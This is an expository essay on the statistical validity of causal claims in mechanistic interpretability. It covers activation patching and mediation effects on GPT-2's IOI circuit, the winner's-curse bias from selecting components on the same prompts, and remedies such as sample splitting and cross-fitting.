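# Statistical validity of causal claims about neural network components selected from the same data

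## Network components, interventions and the effects they estimate

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations inside a trained neural network produce its behaviour. Much of the work is localisation, which means finding the parts of the network that matter for some behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. Researchers usually take a set of prompts, alter each part of the network in turn, record how much the output changes, and select the parts whose alteration changed it most. They report those parts as causes of the behaviour and use the same measurements as the sizes of their effects.

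Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard procedure as intervening on every candidate part and plotting the results so that the important parts stand out. To avoid judging the plot by eye, they counted a part as detected when its effect, averaged over 500 prompts, lay two standard deviations from the mean effect. In an early and influential application, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) ranked 144 parts of a language model by their effect on gender bias and found that intervening on ten was enough to match the effect of intervening on all 144. The list of candidates is often much longer because, as *PatchLens* (2026) notes, in practice researchers sweep over layers, text positions and pairs of prompts.

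Whether such numbers deserve belief is a statistical question, and nobody can answer it without first saying what the numbers are estimates of.

### The IOI task and its circuit

The standard test case is GPT-2 small, an early language model, on the task of indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." and should continue with "Mary", the recipient. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated these sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and items. They scored the model by its logit difference, which is the recipient's logit minus the other name's. A logit is the model's raw score for a possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before it converts the scores to probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the recipient's name had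 the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

A component is any part of a network that a researcher can intervene on. One example is an attention head, which moves information between positions in the text. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. A component can also be a single neuron, an edge between two parts, or a feature of a sparse autoencoder, which is a separate model trained to reconstruct the network's activations as a sparse combination of many learned features. An activation is the number or vector that a component produces on a given prompt. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys these choices and finds no single best one, since neurons and heads are easy to enumerate but often don't correspond to the concepts people care about.

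Working backwards from the output, Wang and colleagues arrived at 26 heads in seven classes. They called this a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that produces the behaviour. Some of the heads detect that "John" occurs twice. The S-Inhibition heads (S for subject) then steer attention away from the repeated name, and the Name Mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. Two heads push against the correct answer, and the researchers found eight backup heads only after knocking out the Name Movers. With every head outside the circuit knocked out, the 26 kept 87% of the logit difference. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes the IOI circuit as roughly the nearest thing available to a known correct answer for a realistic language model, which is why so much of the evidence on search and selection comes from these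 144 heads.

### Ablation and activation patching

To find out what a component contributes, a researcher replaces its activation and lets the rest of the network run as usual. In ablation, the replacement is zero, the component's mean activation over a set of prompts, or its activation on a randomly drawn prompt. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, and they note that zero is an arbitrary value and that later parts of the network may rely on the average activation as a kind of constant. They instead used means over sentences with the same templates but three unrelated names, which preserved the grammar but removed the repeated name. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) adds that zero ablation and added noise can push the network into states that ordinary inputs don't produce, so the resulting change in output may be a poor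 guide to what the component normally does.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it had in a run on another specific prompt. The technique is also called interchange intervention, causal tracing or resample ablation (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). The researcher first runs the model on a clean prompt, say "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores the activations. The researcher then runs it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", to get the baseline output, and finally reruns the corrupted prompt with one component's activation replaced by the stored one. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carried some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

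Denoising restores a clean activation in a corrupted run, and noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run. The results also depend on how the input is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda compared two methods, swapping one name for another and adding random noise to the name's representation. On the IOI task, the two methods identified different sets of heads whichever score they used. So a claim about "the effect of this head" is incomplete unless the researcher specifies the replacement and the prompts.

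### The effect as an average over prompts

A definition that covers all of these cases needs two prompts. Call the prompt on which the network runs the base, b, and the prompt that supplies the replacement activation the donor, d. Let g be a score computed from the output, such as the logit difference. Write g(b) for the score of an untouched run, and g(b, Mⱼ(d)) for the score of a run on b in which component j has the activation it would have on d. The effect of component j is then

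θⱼ = E[ g(b, Mⱼ(d)) − g(b) ],

where E is the average over the distribution from which the pairs (b, d) come. For zero or mean ablation, a constant takes the place of Mⱼ(d). If a component supports the behaviour, θⱼ is positive under denoising and negative under noising, and papers that use noising often flip the sign so that a big drop counts as a big effect.

θⱼ is the estimand, the population quantity that a study sets out to estimate. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that circuit discovery has always assumed a target of this form, usually without writing it down. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, asks for the same thing from evaluations: a bounded score, a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. If any of those changes, so does the estimand.

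A study with n pairs measures one difference Dᵢ for each pair i and estimates θⱼ by the sample mean, D̄ = (1/n) Σ Dᵢ. The standard error of this estimate is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences across pairs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated all 144 heads at once on 1,000 IOI pairs and found that the logit difference fell by 3.68 ± 0.15 (95% interval). If that margin is the usual 1.96 standard errors, the standard error is about 0.077 and the standard deviation across pairs is about 2.4. So the effect varies a great deal from pair to pair, but the margin on the average is only about 4% of the estimate.

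Raw logit differences are hard to compare across tasks, so many papers report normalised recovery instead:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

Suppose the clean prompt scores 4, the corrupted prompt −4 and the patched run −2. The patch has recovered 2 of a possible 8, or 0.25. A value of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean score. A study can compute this ratio for each pair and then average, or average the numerators and denominators separately and then divide. These are different estimands, and the per-pair ratio is unstable when the clean and corrupted scores are close. Asiaee also clips each ratio to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping makes some guaranteed intervals possible, but it gives a head that reliably moves the score away from the right answer the same 0 as a head that does nothing.

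### Total, direct and indirect effects

The theory behind patching comes from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) describes a drug that gives patients headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug therefore acts on the disease both directly and through aspirin, and a manufacturer thinking of eliminating the headaches would want to know how much of the benefit would remain.

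In a network, the cause is the switch from the corrupted prompt x′ to the clean prompt x, the mediator is component j, and the outcome is the score g. Pearl's three effects become:

- Total effect: TE = E[ g(x) − g(x′) ]. Change the prompt and let everything respond.
- Natural direct effect: NDE = E[ g(x, Mⱼ(x′)) − g(x′) ]. Change the prompt, but hold component j at the activation it had before.
- Natural indirect effect: NIE = E[ g(x′, Mⱼ(x)) − g(x′) ]. Leave the prompt alone, and give component j the activation it would have had after the change.

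The expression for the natural indirect effect (NIE) describes the denoising experiment, with x′ as the base and x as the donor. Normalised recovery equals the NIE divided by the total effect when its numerator and denominator are averaged separately.

Vig and colleagues gave a GPT-2 model prompts like "The nurse said that", after which it assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she". Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed these probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%. This change is the total effect for the prompt, which they measured as a ratio, whereas Pearl uses a difference. To measure the indirect effect of one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it takes when the prompt has "man".

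Natural effects like these are hard to measure in medicine. To measure a patient's indirect effect directly, a doctor would need to know how much aspirin the patient would take if treated, and then give that much to the same patient untreated. Pearl notes that such repeat tests on the same people are rarely feasible, so trials can estimate natural effects only under extra assumptions. With a neural network, however, a researcher can run the same prompt under any intervention as often as needed, as Vig and colleagues point out, and so compute the effect for each pair of prompts.

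Noising gives something slightly different. The drop it measures, E[ g(x) − g(x, Mⱼ(x′)) ], equals TE − NDE, which James Robins and Sander Greenland had called the total indirect effect in 1992. In a linear model it coincides with Pearl's NIE. In a transformer it need not, and the gap can be large: for head 9 in layer 9, one of the Name Movers, Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured 2.58 by denoising and 0.29 by noising on the same 1,000 pairs. (The difference is an interaction between the head and the rest of the network.)

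Papers also use the term "natural indirect effect" for different quantities. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use it for the noising quantity, as does *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), while Pearl and Vig's group use it for the denoising one. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) prefers the noising version because it and the direct effect always add up to the total. Either choice is defensible, but a reader has to check which prompt the network was running on before comparing two papers' numbers.

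### What is random when the network is deterministic

After training, the weights are fixed, and the same prompt with the same intervention gives the same output. Asiaee states that the network itself has no randomness and that chance enters only through the sampling of inputs and interventions.

The first source of variation is the choice of prompts. Méloux and colleagues computed exact effects for individual edges of GPT-2 small, one prompt pair at a time, and found that the standard deviation across pairs was often close to half the mean. At that ratio, a study needs about 100 pairs to estimate an edge's average effect to within 10%. The choice of donor prompt adds more variation, since the same sentence gives a different result when the replacement comes from a different donor. Many searches avoid the computation that exact patching requires by using edge attribution patching, which predicts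 the effect of a patch from gradients. Those scores varied more, often with a standard deviation above the mean, which raises the requirement to more than 400 pairs. A confidence interval around their average describes the approximate effect, which may differ from the exact effect however many prompts are used.

Search procedures can use random numbers too. Some methods add random noise to a prompt, and a search may start from random subsets of components or a random sample of prompts. The seed for these draws can affect which component the search selects, but not the value of θⱼ for a given component, provided the seed doesn't also generate the intervention.

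Results can also vary between training runs. A claim about GPT-2 small concerns one set of weights, so training is not a source of randomness for it. But for a claim that language models of this kind develop Name Mover heads, the unit of study is the trained network, and a thousand prompts on one network are a sample of one. Méloux and colleagues resampled prompts thoroughly for three models, but used a single set of weights for each, so their figures don't measure variation between training runs.

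A similar question arises with the templates used to generate sentences. The standard error s/√n is right for the population of sentences that Wang and colleagues' generator produces, because each new sentence is an independent draw from that population. But the generator's 15 templates are a small sample of English sentences with an indirect object, so generating more sentences from them doesn't help much in estimating the effect for such sentences in general.

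### Does a fully observable network need inference?

One can object that there is nothing to infer, because every weight is known, anyone can read any activation, and a rerun gives the same answer.

The objection is correct for claims about the tested prompts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that, on 860 of their 1,000 pairs, ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference less than ablating only the 26 heads of the circuit. That is a count, and it needs no p-value. As a statement about IOI sentences from the same generator, however, 86% is an estimate, with a 95% interval of roughly 84% to 88%. Hardly anyone limits their claims to the tested prompts. "This head moves names" is a claim about sentences that nobody has run, and generalizing from the tested prompts to those sentences is ordinary statistical inference.

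Prompts are easy to generate, so researchers studying a single component can reasonably run 100,000 of them and ignore standard errors. This is impractical when they search over many components. By Méloux and colleagues' count, the number of forward passes needed to patch every edge exactly is twice the number of edges times the number of prompts. Researchers therefore use fewer prompts in the studies that compare the most candidates.

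### Tests and intervals for a component named in advance

Suppose a researcher has read about head 9 in layer 9 and wants to test it on new IOI sentences. She specifies the head, the intervention, the score and the number of prompts before she runs anything.

The null hypothesis is the claim that a test can reject. Here it is θⱼ = 0, meaning that replacing this head's activation makes no difference on average over the distribution. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For a sample mean, the usual measure of extremeness is D̄ divided by its standard error, and a ratio beyond about 2 in either direction gives p < 0.05 in a large sample. A p-value is valid if, for every threshold α, the probability of getting p ≤ α when the null hypothesis is true is at most α. With a threshold of 0.05, a head with no average effect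 is then wrongly judged to have one at most 5% of the time.

A confidence interval gives a range for θⱼ, most often D̄ ± 1.96 standard errors. Its coverage is the share of repeated studies, each with fresh prompts, in which the interval contains the true θⱼ. A 95% interval is valid if its coverage is at least 95%. Coverage is a property of the procedure, since any one interval either contains θⱼ or doesn't.

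The factor 1.96 relies on the sample mean being roughly normal, which is a reasonable assumption for several hundred prompts without extreme outliers. A common alternative is the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the prompts with replacement, recomputes the mean each time and takes the middle 95% of the results. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) computes its patching error bars this way, from 1,000 resamples of the source prompts. Both methods are approximate. For scores between 0 and 1, such as clipped recovery, Asiaee offers an interval based on Hoeffding's inequality, with guaranteed coverage at any sample size. Its half-width is √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), where δ is the permitted error rate. For 1,000 prompts and δ = 0.05, the half-width is 0.043. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, the normal interval would have a half-width of 0.012, less than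 a third of that.

A confidence interval for a component's effect is usually more informative than a test of whether the effect is zero. In a densely connected network, hardly any component has an average effect of exactly zero, so with enough prompts almost every head will have a small p-value. A stricter test would use the null hypothesis that the effect is under 1% of the model's logit difference, the level that Wang and colleagues treated as nontrivial for heads in their circuit.

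Zhang and Nanda's two-standard-deviation rule compares a head's effect with the spread of effects across other heads. It resembles a significance test but isn't one, because it doesn't use the standard error across prompts. The cut-off is therefore no stricter with 20 prompts than with 500.

All of these guarantees assume that researchers fixed j before drawing the prompts. Usually, they instead choose the component with the largest measured effect, using the same sample to select it and to estimate its effect. The estimate then tends to be too large (the winner's curse). *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, suggests that statisticians develop tools for this setting, namely multiple-testing frameworks for validating circuits when researchers screen thousands of neurons.

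## How choosing a component from the data distorts its measured effect

Every measured effect is a true effect plus a sampling error that depends on which prompts the researcher drew. A head with a large measurement may have a large true effect, a large upward error, or some of each. Picking the head with the largest measurement therefore favours upward errors, even if each head's estimate is correct on average.

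A short argument shows this without assuming that the errors are normal or independent. Write Xⱼ for the estimate of component j's effect, with E[Xⱼ] = θⱼ. Let w be the component with the largest estimate in a given sample, and m the component with the largest true effect. X_w is never smaller than X_m, because w has the largest estimate of all. Averaging over samples,

E[X_w] ≥ E[X_m] = θ_m ≥ E[θ_w].

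The left-hand side is the average effect researchers would report, and the right-hand side is the average true effect of the heads they would select. The two sides are equal if m always ranks first, but if another head sometimes overtakes m, the reported effect is too large on average.

### The largest of many estimates

In the worst case, none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads has any effect on the behaviour. Suppose that their estimated effects are independent and normal with the same standard error σ. The largest estimate is below xσ only if all 144 are, which has probability Φ(x)¹⁴⁴, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The largest estimate therefore has a mean of 2.63σ, so the top head will typically appear to have an effect of more than two and a half standard errors.

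An ordinary 95% interval around the top estimate contains the true value, zero, only if that estimate is below 1.96σ. This requires all 144 heads' estimates to be below 1.96σ. Each is with probability 0.975, so the coverage is 0.975¹⁴⁴, or 2.6%. (The chance that the top estimate falls below −1.96σ is negligible.) If the researcher ranks heads by absolute size, the top one averages about 2.9σ and coverage drops to 0.95¹⁴⁴, or 0.06%.

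For a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features, the largest null estimate averages about 4.1σ. This search has 222 times as many candidates as the search over heads, but the bias is only about 1.6 times as large, since the bias can't exceed σ√(2 ln N) for N candidates. Coverage is 0.975³²⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 1 in 10³⁵².

Selecting a list of top components also inflates their estimated effects. When no component has a real effect, the ten largest of 144 estimates average about 1.9σ, and the 100 largest of 32,000 average about 3.0σ. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) notes that scientists often pursue a set of top candidates instead of just one, and that uncorrected estimates for the set tend to be too optimistic.

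Real searches usually include some true effects, which makes the distortion smaller. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated ordinary 90% intervals for the largest of several estimates, using 2,000 data sets at each signal strength. The intervals contained the true value in 0.85% of data sets with no signal, 77.9% with a medium signal and 88.8% with a strong one.

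Bootstrapping the chosen head's effect doesn't correct for selection, because redrawing the prompts for a head the researcher has already picked reproduces the sampling error but not the picking. *Does a Developed Comorbidity Index Really Add Value?* (2026) reports a medical example in which researchers choose the best of several candidate risk scores and estimate its benefit from the same 150 observations. The standard percentile bootstrap's intervals fell short of their stated coverage as soon as there was any selection. The single-step bootstrap worked with one candidate, but with 100 candidates its intervals contained the true benefit only 70% of the time.

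### Selection by a threshold

Many studies keep every component above a cut-off instead of the single best. The bias then has an exact formula. Let X be normal with mean θ and standard deviation σ, let the researcher report it only if it exceeds c, and write a = (c − θ)/σ for the distance from the true effect to the cut-off in standard errors. Since X = θ + σZ for a standard normal Z, the task is to find the average of Z among values above a. The normal density φ satisfies φ′(z) = −zφ(z), so the integral of zφ(z) from a upwards is φ(a). Dividing by the probability of exceeding a gives

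E[X | X > c] = θ + σ φ(a)/(1 − Φ(a)).

The table applies this to a cut-off of two standard errors. All effects are in standard errors.

| True effect | Chance of passing | Average estimate if it passes | Coverage of the ordinary 95% interval if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2.37 | 0% |
| 1 | 16% | 2.53 | 84% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.80 | 95% |
| 3 | 84% | 3.29 | 97% |
| 4 | 98% | 4.06 | 97% |

When a component with a true effect of one standard error is selected, its estimated effect is on average 2.5 times its true size. Correct coverage after selection doesn't imply an unbiased estimate. In the third row, the interval has exactly its nominal coverage, although the estimate is 40% too high on average. An ordinary interval misses equally often on either side, but here every miss is an overestimate.

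Sarfati and Vilfort (2026), in *“Post” Pre-Analysis Plans*, studied the same problem in experimental economics, where researchers add unregistered analyses because the data made them look interesting. They re-analysed an experiment on sleep among the urban poor and corrected for the decision to report, which changed some conclusions substantially and others not at all. The correction was large for results near the reporting boundary and almost zero for those well inside it. No correction is needed if the reason for reporting is independent of the estimate, for example if it came from a pilot study on a separate sample.

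### When the distortion is negligible

With two candidates of equal standard error σ and independent estimates, the average overstatement of whichever ranks first is

√2 σ φ(δ/(√2 σ)),

where δ is the gap between their true effects. For equal effects this is 0.56σ. A gap of three standard errors reduces it to 0.06σ, and a gap of five to 0.001σ. So what matters for the top-ranked head is its distance from the heads just below it, and a head can be far from zero and still have close rivals.

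Using more prompts shrinks the standard error, which reduces how much selection inflates the measured effect. If a head has a true effect of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, its effect equals one standard error with 100 prompts. When such a head passes the two-standard-error cut-off, its measured effect is about 0.25 on average. With 1,600 prompts, the true effect equals four standard errors, and the average measured effect after passing the cut-off is 0.101.

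Selection noise is a more serious concern for smaller samples and weaker components than for the best-known circuits. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that for 22 of the 26 IOI heads, the standard deviation of the effect across prompt pairs exceeded its mean. But even if a head's standard deviation is three times its mean, 1,000 pairs put its mean effect more than ten standard errors from zero. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes choosing 12 candidate neurons using a single prompt per question. One prompt gives no estimate of variation between prompts, so the study had good reason to freeze the 12 neurons and test them on rephrasings.

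Researchers usually measure all heads on the same prompts, so the estimates can be correlated. Positive correlation reduces the distortion. For example, a sample with unusually easy prompts may raise many estimates together, which doesn't help any one head overtake the others. If every pair of the 144 null estimates has correlation ρ, the largest averages 2.63σ√(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.5 this is 1.86σ, and the ordinary 95% interval has coverage of about 55%, which is still very poor but higher than the 2.6% for independent estimates. Negative correlation increases the distortion. It could plausibly arise between heads that substitute for each other, if one performs the task on some prompts and the other on the rest.

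The standard errors can also differ between heads. A head whose effect varies a lot from prompt to prompt is more likely to have a large upward error, so ranking by the raw average favours noisy heads. Dividing each average by its standard error removes this advantage, but it ranks heads by the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the effect.

### Where selection enters

A paper may report one effect for one head after also searching over token positions and output scores, in which case counting only the heads understates the search. Suppose a researcher tries 144 heads at 12 token positions with three output scores, which makes 5,184 candidates. If none has a real effect, the largest estimate could average up to about 3.7σ, compared with 2.6σ for the heads alone. Many of the candidates will be strongly correlated, so the true figure is lower.

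Researchers often choose the layer from the data. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of claims about how models explain their own answers, notes that picking a layer by the size of a pilot intervention's effect biases the test that follows. Its own rule avoids this bias by not using intervention results, but it can't distinguish a layer where the model merely encodes a piece of information from one where the model uses it. Choosing a token position raises the same issue. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) treats the same component at different positions as separate candidates, which allowed much smaller circuits but also increases the number of candidates to search.

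The score used to rank components also affects which ones are selected. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) reproduced a method that ranks attention heads by their contribution to socially biased answers. The original description left one vector in the formula unclear, and two reasonable readings of it produced lists of ten heads with only two in common. The type of corruption can also change which heads are selected, as Zhang and Nanda found on the IOI task. Trying several of these options and reporting the one with the clearest result adds another selection step.

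Choices of this kind can matter far more than the sample of prompts. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) ranked the heads of a model that processes images and text. Two random halves of the same data agreed on 96 to 99 of the top 100 heads. Changing the image collection left a median of 84 in common, changing the type of query left 55, and changing the text positions from which attention was measured left 49. Splitting the data in half within a single setting would have shown only the near-perfect agreement.

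Thresholds are usually a matter of judgement too. For the backup heads in the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues used a cut-off of 2%, which they described as arbitrary. If a researcher sets the cut-off after seeing the estimates, the formula above no longer applies exactly, because c then depends on the data. Screening in stages can also hide how many components were searched. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks all 384 heads of the model Pythia-410M, tests the top 192 one at a time, and then builds a set greedily from the best 48. If all the stages used the same prompts, a correction for 48 candidates would be too small.

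Many studies also discard prompts that the model gets wrong, as the position-aware study did before taking 500 examples for discovery and 500 for evaluation. This different kind of selection changes the estimand to the average effect on prompts the model answers correctly, and drawing more prompts doesn't recover the average over all prompts. The change is slight for IOI sentences, since GPT-2 small prefers the right name on over 99% of them. On a task with 60% accuracy, however, 40% of the prompts are discarded, and the components that push towards wrong answers may matter most on those prompts.

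Finally, the component itself can come from the data. A researcher may fit a subspace, a set of directions in the space of activations, by searching infinitely many candidates for the one with the largest patching effect. Sparse autoencoder features also come from training, and they depend on its random seed. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) trained 15 sparse dictionaries on one network and used features from each to steer it. On average, the dictionaries did worse than steering along the difference between two mean activations, but the best one did no worse. The spread between seeds was larger than the effect in question, so reporting only the best seed could have supported the opposite conclusion. Even the replacement value in an ablation can be fitted to the test prompts. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) avoids this by using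 separate prompts to choose the heads, construct their replacement activations and measure the effect.

### Three claims about a selected head

Suppose a search over 144 heads ranks head 9 in layer 9 first. The claim "We found the most important head, and its effect is 0.3" could then be about any of three things.

The claim could be about the named head. The target is then the fixed number θ for head 9 in layer 9. Conditional coverage is how often the reported interval contains θ across repeated studies in which this same head ranks first.

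The claim could instead be about whichever head ranks first. The target then changes from sample to sample, and the relevant coverage, called unconditional, averages over all the heads that might have ranked first. This suits someone evaluating an automatic procedure, such as one that finds and removes the top head in each of many models.

An interval's overall coverage can differ greatly from its coverage given which candidate ranked first. Neufeld and colleagues simulated a case with one true effect of four standard errors and no effect in any other candidate. The ordinary 90% interval around the largest estimate contained that candidate's true effect in 85.2% of data sets, not far below the nominal 90%. Coverage was 93.6% when the real effect ranked first and 0% when any other candidate did, so the search must have picked the wrong candidate in about 9% of data sets.

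Neufeld and colleagues argue for the conditional guarantee because a government that adopts the programme that did best in a trial wants a sound estimate for that programme, particularly if it wasn't really the best. They accept that others may reasonably prefer the unconditional guarantee, since conditional guarantees can leave almost no statistical power. The conditional guarantee seems the better fit for most interpretability papers, because readers remember "head 9 in layer 9" and later work ablates that head, not whichever one a new search would rank first.

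The last possibility is a claim about the ranking, that no other head has a larger effect. This depends on differences between heads, so an interval for one head doesn't settle it. Suppose two heads have true effects of 0.30 and 0.28, with independent estimates and standard errors of 0.02. Both effects are at least 14 standard errors from zero, and selection inflates the winner's estimate by only about 3%, but the estimates put the two heads in the wrong order in 24% of studies.

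The estimated effect size can be badly wrong even when the ranking is correct. If one head has a true effect of two standard errors and 143 others have no effect, that head ranks first in a little over a quarter of samples. In those samples, its average estimate is just over three standard errors, about 50% too large. A replication that finds the same head again supports the ranking but provides little evidence about whether the original effect size was right.

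### Double dipping in neuroimaging

Neuroscientists use the term "double dipping" for choosing a question and answering it with the same data. Statisticians worried about this practice long before neuroscientists did. Neufeld and colleagues trace the concern to the economist Tjalling Koopmans in 1949, and quote the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 1992 called the practice "a quiet scandal in the statistical community".

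Brain imaging made the problem hard to ignore because a scan contains so many candidates. Software divides the brain into small volumes called voxels, and researchers test each one for a response. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) describes a famous 2009 demonstration in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time didn't correct for the number of tests, so they detected responses that didn't exist.

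In the same year, Edward Vul and colleagues criticised studies that linked brain activity to personality and emotion. Such a study might pick the voxels whose activity correlated most strongly with people's answers to a questionnaire, and report the average correlation in those voxels for the same people. Some of the relationships may have been real, but their reported sizes were far too large. These studies are a closer parallel to a table of top attention heads than the salmon is, since few people doubt that some heads matter. Also in 2009, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues documented how common double dipping was in neuroscience.

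Interpretability researchers can avoid the error more easily than brain-imaging researchers, who must pay for every participant and may have only a few dozen, whereas new templated prompts cost almost nothing. But Méloux, Dirupo and their co-authors think that interpretability has a deeper problem than the one in the salmon study, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same network.

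### How far do effects shrink on new prompts?

The theory predicts that a selected component's effect will be smaller, on average, on fresh prompts than on the discovery prompts. No published study appears to measure that shrinkage directly for patching or ablation in a language model, even though several have the data needed to do so.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, chose five of GPT-2 small's heads on 100 examples of a word-copying task and tested them on another 100. On the held-out examples, ablating a head lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.412 nats (natural-log units). The paper doesn't report the average on the first 100, so the difference can't be calculated. It was probably small, because the held-out average is about 13 standard errors from zero and all 144 heads ranked almost the same on both sets. Guo,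 Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, selected features on 7,063 prompts and measured every intervention on a separate 1,755. This avoids the winner's curse, but the size of the bias it would have caused can't be measured without interventions on the selection prompts.

The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from an image model. In *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, Ranka and Chopra (2026) looked for channels (groups of units in an image network) that responded to visual illusions, and selected 140 using 35 images. Zeroing these channels reduced the illusion signal in a later layer by 43.8% on the same images. When they left out one image at a time, selected channels using the other 34, and tested on the one left out, the median reduction was 21.8%.

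So the effect fell by about half, but that figure shouldn't be applied to attention heads. The sample was tiny, and a percentage reduction measured on a single image is unstable. The comparison also sets a result for all 35 images together against a median over single images, and these could differ even without selection. Finally, the researchers chose channels by how differently they responded to two regions of each image, not by their ablation effect, so the derivations above don't match this case exactly.

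Testing a component on a different kind of prompt doesn't measure the winner's curse either. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested IOI circuits on variants of the sentences used to find them. A circuit found on one ordering of the two names scored −0.12 for faithfulness on that ordering and 0.20 on the other. A circuit found on two-person sentences scored 0.07 on those and −0.62 on sentences with three people. Scores moved in both directions because changing the population of prompts changed the circuits' true faithfulness.

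Researchers could estimate how much selection inflates a component's measured effect by adapting a method from work on choosing among saved versions of a model during fine-tuning. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) splits the test items in half at random, picks the best version on one half and scores that version on both halves. It calls the average difference over many splits same-item optimism. Anyone who has saved the effect of each head on each prompt could do this for heads without running the network again. Each selection would use only half the prompts, so the standard errors would be about 1.4 times as large and the result would tend to overstate the inflation in the full sample.

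## Choosing on one set of prompts and testing on another

The simplest remedy is to choose the components using one set of prompts (the discovery prompts) and use held-out prompts only to test that choice. Neufeld and colleagues trace this method, called sample splitting, at least as far back as a 1975 paper by the statistician David Cox.

### Why splitting works

Suppose a search over the discovery prompts picks head j. If the held-out prompts are independent of the discovery prompts, nothing that happened in the search affects the distribution of the held-out measurements. Given the discovery prompts, j is a fixed head, just as if the researcher had read about it in an earlier paper. An ordinary 95% interval C computed from the held-out prompts therefore satisfies

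P(θⱼ is in C | discovery prompts) ≥ 0.95.

This holds for every set of discovery prompts that leads to the selection of head j, so it also holds on average over those sets. That average is the conditional coverage required for a claim about a named head. The held-out mean is also an unbiased estimate of θⱼ, so it has no winner's curse.

The argument doesn't depend on how the researcher chose the component. They can study plots, try three scores and drop a layer that looks odd, without recording any of it, as long as they don't use the held-out prompts. To choose and test on the same prompts, the researcher usually needs an exact description of the selection rule.

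A researcher who tests five selected heads on held-out prompts, and wants all five confidence intervals to contain the true effects, still has to correct for five tests, but not for the 144 heads she searched. If she then reports only the head with the largest held-out effect, she is selecting on the held-out prompts, so her estimate again tends to be too high, though only slightly (a small winner's curse).

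Splitting requires several independent measurements of each candidate. Neufeld and colleagues point out that splitting is useless when the data contain only one number per candidate. For the same reason, nobody can split a published table that gives only each head's average effect.

### What it costs

If a fraction ε of the prompts is used for discovery, the standard error on the held-out prompts is 1/√(1 − ε) times what it would be on all the prompts. An even split makes the confidence interval 1.41 times as wide. For a head whose true effect is three times the full-sample standard error, the same split lowers the chance of getting p < 0.05 from 85% to 56%.

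Splitting the prompts also makes the search less accurate. In the earlier example of two heads with true effects of 0.30 and 0.28, the search ranked them in the wrong order 24% of the time with the full sample and 31% of the time with half of it. Using more prompts for the search improves the choice of head but weakens the test, so the best division depends on whether finding the right head or measuring its effect is harder.

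These losses matter most when prompts are scarce. Interpretability researchers can usually generate more, and the test takes little compute because it involves only the chosen components. Ablating 144 heads on 1,000 prompts takes 144,000 runs of the model, whereas ablating five heads on 10,000 new prompts takes 50,000 and gives standard errors about a third as large. For templated tasks, researchers therefore rarely have a good reason to halve an existing sample instead of generating a new one.

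### Repeated splits and cross-fitting

With a small fixed data set, the result can depend on which prompts land in which half. Researchers can repeat the random split many times and look at the range of held-out results. They can also use cross-fitting, in which they divide the prompts into, say, five groups, choose components on four, test them on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been the test group once. The average of the five results then draws on tests of every prompt.

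With both methods, different splits may select different heads. If they do, the average describes the search procedure rather than any one head.

Splitting the same prompts more times doesn't add data. Suppose every split selects the same head. Its held-out mean, averaged over all possible halves, equals its mean over all n prompts. The standard error of that mean is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation across prompts, however many splits the researcher runs. The held-out means from random halves of one data set also have a standard deviation of about s/√n. A researcher who treats 200 splits as independent results would divide this by √200 and get a standard error 14 times too small.

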